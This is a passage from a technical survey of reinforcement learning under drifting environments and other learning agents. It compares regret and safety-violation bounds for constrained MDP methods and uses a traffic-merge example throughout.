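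Both versions have regret of order √(SA) × Δ^(1/6)T^(5/6), with S states and A actions. If the drift is 1 over a million steps and the factor √(SA) is left out, the average regret is 0.1 per step, compared with about 0.03 for SWUCRL2-CW. The second version does not need the budget as an input, but the average regret falls slowly in both versions, and halving it under a constant budget takes 64 times as many steps.

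### When one agent's restart is another agent's drift

All these methods face a further difficulty when the other agents also learn. Wei and Luo assume that the environment fixes every round's reward function before the run begins, which rules out agents that respond to the learner's restarts. In the bandit-over-learning methods, the master credits each phase's reward to the setting it used in that phase, although the other agents may still be responding to an earlier setting.

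Because each restart brings a burst of exploration, two agents' restarts can also feed on each other. As an illustration, suppose both restart on schedules and each sets its block length to allow for the other's restarts. Each restart changes the other agent's payoffs by up to c when the exploration starts and by up to c again when it ends. If one agent restarts every W rounds, the other's variation budget is up to 2cT/W, and its best block length is

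(W / 2c)^(2/3)

With c = 1 and a first block length of 10,000, the second agent should restart about every 292 rounds. The first should then restart every 28 rounds, the second every 6, and soon both restart in every round. With c = 0.1, they settle on restarting every 25 rounds, and each loses about 0.4 per round, ignoring constants, even though the game never changes.

Restarting only after a detected change avoids this spiral if the agents' restarts rarely trigger one another. Suppose each restart has a 30 per cent chance of triggering a restart in any given other agent. The expected total number of restarts, including the first, is then about 1.4 with two agents and 10 with four, but infinite with five. Less sensitive detectors reduce the risk but take longer to respond to real changes.

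A learner could instead watch the others and estimate how fast they change. Suppose 10,000 rounds pass without a change. If the chance of a change is the same in every round, it is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, which still allows about 300 changes in the next million rounds. Even this weak limit fails if the chance varies. An agent could go 10,000 rounds without a change because its company replaces its model only every 100,000 rounds, or because it keeps its policy fixed until the learner changes its own.

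With an adaptive method such as MASTER, the learner doesn't have to predict the drift. MASTER's bound applies to whatever drift occurs, provided the drift doesn't depend on the learner. But because the size of the bound depends on that drift, the designer learns it only after the run, too late to use it in deciding whether to deploy the agent.

A limit known in advance has to come from knowledge of how the other agents work. For example, Mao and colleagues' theorem about a partner on the same team assumes that the number of changes in the partner's chosen actions is at most about T^β, with β below 1. They note that many existing algorithms satisfy such a limit. Under this limit, the learner's average reward approaches at least a fixed share of what the best joint policy would earn, and the share depends on how much damage a poor partner can do. However, the learner in this setting can't see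 its partner's actions, so it can't check the count itself.

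## What happens to safety constraints as drift grows

Average regret can be low even if a short run of rounds is very bad. That may be acceptable when the losses are financial, but not when they are collisions. At the merge, drift can push the learner's expected safety cost above its limit of 0.1 a round before the learner detects the change.

### Acting on old information

Suppose the learner sets p, its probability of going, using the exact value of q from 50 rounds earlier. While q stays at 0.9, the learner can always go, and its cost is exactly at the limit of 0.1. If q then falls evenly to 0.5 over 1,000 rounds, it is at most 0.02 below the value the learner uses. The cost peaks at 0.12, when q has dropped to 0.88 and the learner is still going every time. By the time the learner has caught up, the total excess over the limit is about 8.

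If q falls to 0.5 all at once, the learner keeps going in each of the next 50 rounds, at a cost of 0.5 per round. The total excess is 20.

Both falls use the same variation budget, because q changes by 0.4 either way. The budget limits the total excess, because the excess in any round is at most the amount by which q fell over the previous 50 rounds. The sum over the run is therefore at most 50 × 0.4 = 20. But the budget doesn't determine how large the excess is in the worst round. The sudden fall raises the cost to five times the limit, while the even fall raises it to only 1.2 times.

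### Putting a price on violations

A learner in a CMDP has to maximise reward and respect the limit at the same time. Primal-dual methods turn this into an ordinary MDP by charging the learner a price λ for its safety cost. In each round the learner maximises

reward − λ × (safety cost − limit)

and the price then changes with step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (safety cost − limit))

The price rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

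In the merge example, suppose the learner always knows the current q but controls its safety cost only through the price. When q is 0.9, it always chooses Go, its cost equals the limit, and a price that starts at 0 stays at 0. When q drops to 0.5, Go still earns 0.1 more than Wait but costs 0.5, which is 0.4 over the limit. The learner keeps choosing Go until the price reaches 0.2. With η = 0.01, the price rises by 0.004 a round, so this takes 50 rounds and again produces a total excess of 20.

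In general, the constraint's Lagrange multiplier rises by at least η times any excess, so the total excess is at most the multiplier's highest value divided by η. A larger η reduces this bound, but it also makes the multiplier fluctuate when the learner has to estimate the constrained quantity from noisy data.

The bound is useful only if the price can't grow indefinitely. The slack condition, also called Slater's condition, ensures this by requiring that some policy keep the cost below the limit by at least a fixed amount, called the slack. At the merge, waiting has zero cost, so the slack is 0.1 for every q. The right price is at most the reward the learner gives up by using the safe policy instead of the best permitted one, divided by the slack. At q = 0.5, the best permitted policy earns 0.42 and waiting earns 0.4, so the right price is at most 0.02/0.1 = 0.2.

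Slack can also depend on the other agents. If the driver behind learns to follow so closely that waiting has a safety cost of 0.12, and the safety cost of going is at least as high, no policy meets the limit.

### Violation bounds from a variation budget

*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) combines a penalty on safety cost with periodic restarts. Its algorithm makes an action more likely if the action's estimated reward is high after the penalty is applied. At fixed intervals, it resets the policy to uniformly random actions, and on a separate schedule it discards old data.

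They measure drift with the usual variation budget, extended to cover changes in safety costs, and with the total change in the best permitted policy from one episode to the next. Neither measure bounds the other. At the merge, a fall in q from 0.41 to 0.39 changes the rewards very little, but the best policy switches from going 17 per cent of the time to never going. *Bandits in Flux*, a 2026 paper on bandits with adversarial constraints, also tracks changes in the costs separately from changes in the learner's benchmark.

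The learner must know both totals in advance, as well as one of two further things. If it knows that every episode has a slack of at least γ, it can cap the price. Its dynamic regret and its total violation over T episodes are then both of order

Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) / γ

where Δ is the sum of the two drift measures, and the factors for states, actions and episode length are left out. If there may be no slack, the learner has to know how much the safety costs and next-state probabilities drift within each block. The algorithm adds a term that pulls the price back towards zero, and the designer can trade regret against violation. Regret of order T^(2/3) comes with violation of order T^(5/6), or both can be of order T^(3/4). Ding and Lavaei suggest this version for supply chains and energy systems, where demand forecasts may be available.

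When q falls from 0.9 to 0.5, rewards and safety costs each change by 0.4. The best p drops from 1 to 0.2, which adds 1.6 to the second measure. With a slack of 0.1 and a million rounds, the violation bound is about 170,000, or an average of 0.17 a round above the limit of 0.1. This ignores constants and logarithms but includes the factor for two actions. Lowering the average to 0.01 takes nearly five billion rounds. The bound is very loose here, since the learner that was 50 rounds late exceeded the limit by a total of 20.

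### Zero violation by tightening the limit

*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) reduces the total violation to zero by making the learner aim for a stricter limit. If the learner aims for 0.1 − ε instead of 0.1, it builds up a reserve of εT over the run, which offsets the excess caused by learning and drift. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) applies the same idea to a setting without drift. It lowers the limit by a fixed amount when the learner must strictly satisfy the original, and raises it when a small violation is acceptable.

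Wei and colleagues' algorithm divides the run into frames, erases its estimates after each frame and updates the price once per frame. With constants and the size of the problem left out, the margin is

ε = Δ^(1/3) / T^(1/5)

where Δ is now just the variation budget. The dynamic regret is of order Δ^(1/3)T^(4/5), partly because the stricter limit costs reward. At the merge with q at 0.9, lowering the limit from 0.1 to 0.09 reduces p from 1 to 0.9 and the reward from 0.9 to 0.85.

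"Zero violation" is a weak guarantee, since it means only that the excesses and shortfalls add up to zero or less. If q drops to 0.5 once in a million rounds, a margin of just 0.00002 per round can offset the excess of 20, but the vehicle still spends 50 rounds at a cost of almost 0.5.

Keeping every round within the limit requires much more. If q falls evenly from 0.9 to 0.5 over 1,000 rounds, a learner that is 50 rounds late would have to aim for 0.083. If q might drop to 0.5 at once, the learner would have to aim for 0.02. It would then go only one time in five while q is still 0.9, which cuts the reward from 0.9 to 0.5.

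More drift requires a larger margin, but the margin can't exceed the slack, because then no policy would meet the stricter limit. With a slack of δ, the formula allows a budget of at most δ³T^(3/5):

| Episodes | Largest budget with a slack of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| A million | 4 |
| A billion | 250 |
| A trillion | 16,000 |

An opponent that moves by a constant amount each round eventually exceeds this limit, however small its moves. If its moves shrink like 1/√t, its variation budget is up to 3√T, which fits within the limit only after about 10^35 rounds. Once the margin is larger than the slack, the theorem gives no guarantee. At the merge, the penalty would keep rising until the vehicle always waited, which is safe only because waiting there carries no risk.

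The constants make the requirement far stricter. For the merge, with one state, two actions and a budget of 0.8, the condition in the proof holds only after about 10^42 rounds. In a simulated grid world, the algorithm quickly learned to satisfy the constraint, while Mao and colleagues' method and a constrained method for fixed environments did not. So the condition is probably much stronger than necessary, but a designer can't rely on the theorem for any run of realistic length.

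The proof also assumes that no frame has more than an equal share of the drift budget, which excludes the sudden fall at the merge. The designer could raise the assumed budget until the fall fits within one frame's share, but the budget would then grow faster than the number of rounds and the guarantee would disappear.

If the budget is unknown, a master bandit algorithm can choose among several guesses. Wei and colleagues ignore the reward from any phase that broke the limit and give only a small credit for how close it came, because judging guesses by reward alone would favour settings that break the limit. The regret rises to order T^(8/9), but the total violation is still zero for long enough runs.

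### Counting only the bad rounds

When violation is summed over all rounds, safe rounds can offset a long dangerous period. Suppose q is 0.5, and the learner waits for 400,000 rounds and then goes in every one of the next 100,000. Its cost is 0.1 a round below the limit in the first period and 0.4 above it in the second, so the total violation is zero. The positive violation, which sums only the excess over the limit, is 40,000.

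Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, use positive violation because avoiding one collision doesn't undo another. That argument is incomplete, because the limit itself allows an expected cost of 0.1 in every round. A learner that went with probability 0.2 throughout would have no positive violation but would cause the same expected number of conflicts, 50,000, over the 500,000 rounds. Counting with cancellation limits the total harm, while positive violation also limits how unevenly the risk falls over time. That unevenness matters if each round has its own passengers, because one passenger's safe trip doesn't compensate another. Cancellation may be reasonable for an electricity supplier that can store a surplus.

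Stradi and colleagues prove that regret and positive violation are both of order

√T + C

apart from logarithms and factors for the size of the problem. C adds up how far the expected rewards or safety costs in each episode are from a fixed reference. The reference is chosen to make the sum as small as possible, and C is the larger of the two sums. C can be far from the variation budget, as these figures for Go's safety cost over a million rounds at the merge show:

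| Other vehicle | Variation budget | C | √T + C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops from 0.9 to 0.5 halfway and stays there | 0.4 | 200,000 | 201,000 |
| Drops to 0.5 for 1,000 rounds, then recovers | 0.8 | 400 | 1,400 |
| Alternates between 0.9 and 0.5 every round | 400,000 | 200,000 | 201,000 |

The guarantee therefore suits brief disturbances, such as a rival that experiments and then returns to its old policy. If the rival instead learns a new policy and keeps using it, C grows in proportion to T.

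Like SWUCRL2-CW, the algorithm combines optimism with widened confidence ranges, but it widens the ranges for rewards and safety costs, by an amount that depends on C. Overestimating C worsens the violation bound because more policies appear safe. Underestimating C leaves the violation bound unchanged but can exclude the best policy and increase regret. If C is unknown, a master algorithm runs about log₂T copies of the algorithm with different guesses for C, and it needs a lower bound on the slack.

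The table below keeps only the number of episodes, the drift and the slack γ:

| Method | Regret | Violation | Needed in advance | Can good episodes cancel bad ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei, known slack | Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3)/γ | Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3)/γ | Total drift and γ | Yes |
| Ding and Lavaei, possibly no slack | Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) to Δ^(1/3)T^(3/4) | Δ^(1/3)T^(5/6) to Δ^(1/3)T^(3/4) | Total drift, and the constraint's drift in each block | Yes |
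| Wei and colleagues, known budget | Δ^(1/3)T^(4/5) | 0 for large T | Total drift, spread evenly | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues, unknown budget | Δ^(1/3)T^(8/9) | 0 for large T | Slack | Yes |
| Stradi and colleagues | √T + C | √T + C | C, or a lower bound on the slack | No |

The regret bounds use different benchmarks. In the first four rows, the benchmark is the best policy for each episode that meets the limit in that episode. Stradi and colleagues use the best single policy that meets the limit on average over the run. This policy can't adapt to changes, but it may exceed the limit in some episodes if it stays far enough below it in others.

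### Why arbitrary changes defeat every learner

Drift has to be limited because no algorithm can guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear violation when an adversary chooses the constraints. Stradi and colleagues attribute this result to Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), and note that it applies when regret is measured against the benchmark that satisfies the constraints on average.

A simple example shows the difficulty. The limit is 0.1, and waiting earns nothing and costs nothing. In the first half of the run, going earns 1 and has a safety cost of 0.2. In the second half, neither action earns anything, and one of two things happens:

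- Both actions cost nothing. Going throughout then has an average cost of exactly 0.1, so it is the benchmark, and a learner with sublinear regret must go in almost every round of the first half.
- Both actions cost 0.1. A learner that went throughout the first half is then 0.05T over the limit and has no way to make up for it.

The learner can't tell in the first half which of these will happen, so no strategy works for both. Letting good rounds offset bad ones doesn't help either.

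The environment in this example changes only once, so a small variation budget doesn't rule it out. Ding and Lavaei's guarantee avoids the problem because their benchmark must meet the limit in every episode, so in the first half it could go only half the time. Stradi and colleagues' bound is also consistent with the result, since C is proportional to T here.

One way around the result is to accept less reward. Stradi and colleagues cite an algorithm by Germano and colleagues that keeps violation sublinear under adversarial constraints but guarantees only a fraction of the best reward. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) objects that such methods may not give sublinear regret even when the constraints change only slightly. It asks whether regret and positive violation in bandits can be made to depend only on changes in the constraints. Such a guarantee would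 help a learner whose rivals keep changing its profits but rarely affect its safety.

Some violation is unavoidable even without drift. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) considers a learner that sees only noisy readings of its constraints, and two environments whose fixed constraints differ slightly. Suppose the learner must keep its total violation below 1,000 over a million rounds, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The proof then uses constraints that differ by 0.002, while the average of a million readings has a standard error of 0.001. The learner can't reliably tell the two environments apart, and its regret is at least about 4,600 in one of them.

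A violation of order √T therefore forces linear regret, but avoiding this requires only slightly more violation. If the regret may be at most 1,000, the lower bound on violation is about 1,200, and over longer runs the bound exceeds √T only by a factor of the square root of a logarithm.

### Safety certificates that expire

A limit on the rate of change can protect individual rounds, which a limit on the total can't. Suppose q is 0.9 now and can't fall by more than 0.0004 a round. The learner can then work out how long each probability of going will stay within the safety limit:

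| Probability of going | Lowest safe q | Rounds until the guarantee expires |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.88 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0 | Never |

A learner that is 50 rounds late can choose 0.83 and stay within the limit throughout the next 50 rounds, then recalculate.

The guarantee depends on knowing q at the start. Estimating q with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 225 observations when q is near 0.9, and in that time q can fall by 0.09. A learner that has to estimate q therefore needs a larger margin or an opponent that changes more slowly. A single sudden drop in q invalidates the whole table.

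Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same reasoning to MDPs. They assume the learner knows the current rewards and next-state probabilities exactly, and knows how fast each can change. The set of possible models n steps ahead is n times as wide as the set one step ahead. Their algorithm, RATS, builds a tree of possible futures and chooses the action whose outcome is best if the environment changes in the most damaging way at every branch.

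They also prove that the value of a fixed policy changes by at most nL/(1 − γ) over n steps, where L is the fastest possible change in expected reward per step and γ is the discount factor. With rewards between −1 and 1, this bound covers the full range of possible values after 2/L steps. For L = 0.001, the current model therefore gives no guarantee about a policy's value 2,000 steps later, and it usually stops being useful much sooner.

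One test of RATS used a grid with two bridges, each leading to a goal, with holes on either side. The bridges became slippery over time, and which one was affected more varied between tests. A planner that used only the current model always took the shorter route, over the right bridge. RATS took the longer route, over the left bridge, because the shorter one might become dangerous. RATS earned less than that planner when the left bridge became slippery and more when the right one did. In the worst 5 per cent of runs, RATS earned more on average than a planner given the exact changes in advance, because that planner maximised its average over all runs.

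RATS maximises the worst-case expected reward. It doesn't enforce a separate safety limit, so a designer has to account for danger in the rewards. The search tree also grows very quickly with depth. For 100 states and four actions, a tree six steps deep can have 400^6 endpoints, or about 4 × 10^15.

A learner that doesn't know the current model can instead test whether a new policy is safe before using it. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, define safety as doing no worse than an existing policy that someone already trusts, such as a doctor's initial prescription. Their method, SPIN, is meant to satisfy this for a chosen future episode with, say, 95 per cent probability:

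1. It estimates what the new policy would have earned in each past episode by giving more weight to actions that the new policy would have taken more often.
2. It fits a smooth curve to these estimates and extends it to the chosen episode. It does the same for the trusted policy.
3. It creates many alternative histories by randomly reversing deviations from the curve, and uses the spread of the resulting forecasts as a measure of uncertainty.
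4. It adopts the new policy only if the low end of its forecast is above the high end of the trusted policy's.

Chandak and colleagues assume that performance changes smoothly because limits on rewards and next-state probabilities are too loose. If the discount factor is 0.99, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the changes in next-state probabilities sum to at most 0.0001 per episode, a policy's value could still change by about 1 per episode, enough to cover its full range in 200 episodes.

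They compared SPIN with a similar test that assumed a fixed environment, on a simulated recommender system whose user's interests changed in cycles. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method did worse than the trusted policy, averaged over 1,000 settings of the algorithm:

| Speed of drift | Test that ignored drift | SPIN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 19.8 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 15.3 | 6.4 |
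| 3 | 11.9 | 6.6 |

The test that ignored drift failed most often when the drift was slowest. Faster drift made its data noisier, which lowered the confidence of its estimates, so it kept the trusted policy more often. A designer therefore can't assume that slow change is harmless. SPIN's failure rate stayed close to its 5 per cent target but exceeded it at the two higher speeds. SPIN's guarantee holds only as the number of past episodes goes to infinity, and SPIN also reuses test data to save samples.

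The guarantee ends after the chosen episode, so SPIN has to forecast again for the next one. It also gives no protection if the trusted policy becomes dangerous, because a new policy that is no worse can be just as unsafe. At the merge, for example, a policy of always going is within the limit at q = 0.9 but reaches five times the limit at q = 0.5.

### Penalising unlikely bad outcomes

A designer can also put the dislike of bad outcomes into the objective instead of setting a separate limit. Ding, Jin and Lavaei (2022), in *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, replace the expected reward with

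(1/β) × log(expected value of exp(β × total reward))

A negative β makes the learner risk-averse. At the merge with β = −5, going has a value of 0.45 when q is 0.9, though its expected reward is 0.9. The learner goes only if q is above 0.87.

Such a learner is harder to protect from drift. For episodes of H steps, the dynamic regret is of order e^(|β|H)Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3), leaving out other factors. With β = −5, the exponential factor is about 150 for one-step episodes and 5 × 10^21 for ten-step episodes. Ding and colleagues prove a lower bound that also grows exponentially with |β|H, so no algorithm can avoid this growth. An adaptive version of the algorithm works without being given the budget, but neither version limits how often collisions may occur.

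### When caution provokes the other agent

None of these theorems models how the other agents learn. Chandak and colleagues explicitly exclude drift that depends on past actions. Lecarpentier and Rachelson let the environment change only with time, and Stradi and colleagues assume that the next-state probabilities never change. That last assumption holds at the merge, which has a single state, but it fails in games where other agents' policies affect the next state.

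Part of the theory still carries over because the learner's expected safety cost, like its reward, averages over the other agents' actions. A limit on their path length therefore also limits the drift in safety costs. Unlike regret, violation compares what actually happened with a fixed limit, so measuring it doesn't require knowing how the other agents would have responded to a different policy.

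But tightening the limit does change the learner's policy, and the others may respond. Suppose, as in the earlier version of the merge with gradual responses, that q settles at 0.1 + 0.8p. A learner that always goes then has a cost of exactly 0.1. Now the designers add a small margin and have the learner aim for 0.09. In each phase, the learner sets p from the last q it saw, and the other vehicle then settles into its response:

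| Phase | Learner's p | Other vehicle's q | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The extra caution makes the other vehicle yield less, and the cost rises to two and a half times the limit before the learner switches to waiting. This happens even though q falls by only 0.8 in total, so a small variation budget doesn't prevent it.

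SPIN's estimates would also leave out the other vehicle's response. If the learner has been going 95 per cent of the time, q is 0.86, and reweighting the past data gives an estimated cost of 0.07 for going half the time. The cost rises to 0.25 once the other vehicle responds.

The rate limit is more robust because it doesn't depend on why q changes. If the other vehicle's design prevents q from falling by more than 0.0004 a round, whatever the learner does, the table of expiry times remains valid. A learner that recalculates p every 50 rounds stays within the limit in every round. But it first reduces p to 0.83, which makes the other vehicle yield less often and forces further reductions. The learner still ends up always waiting, earning less than half the reward.
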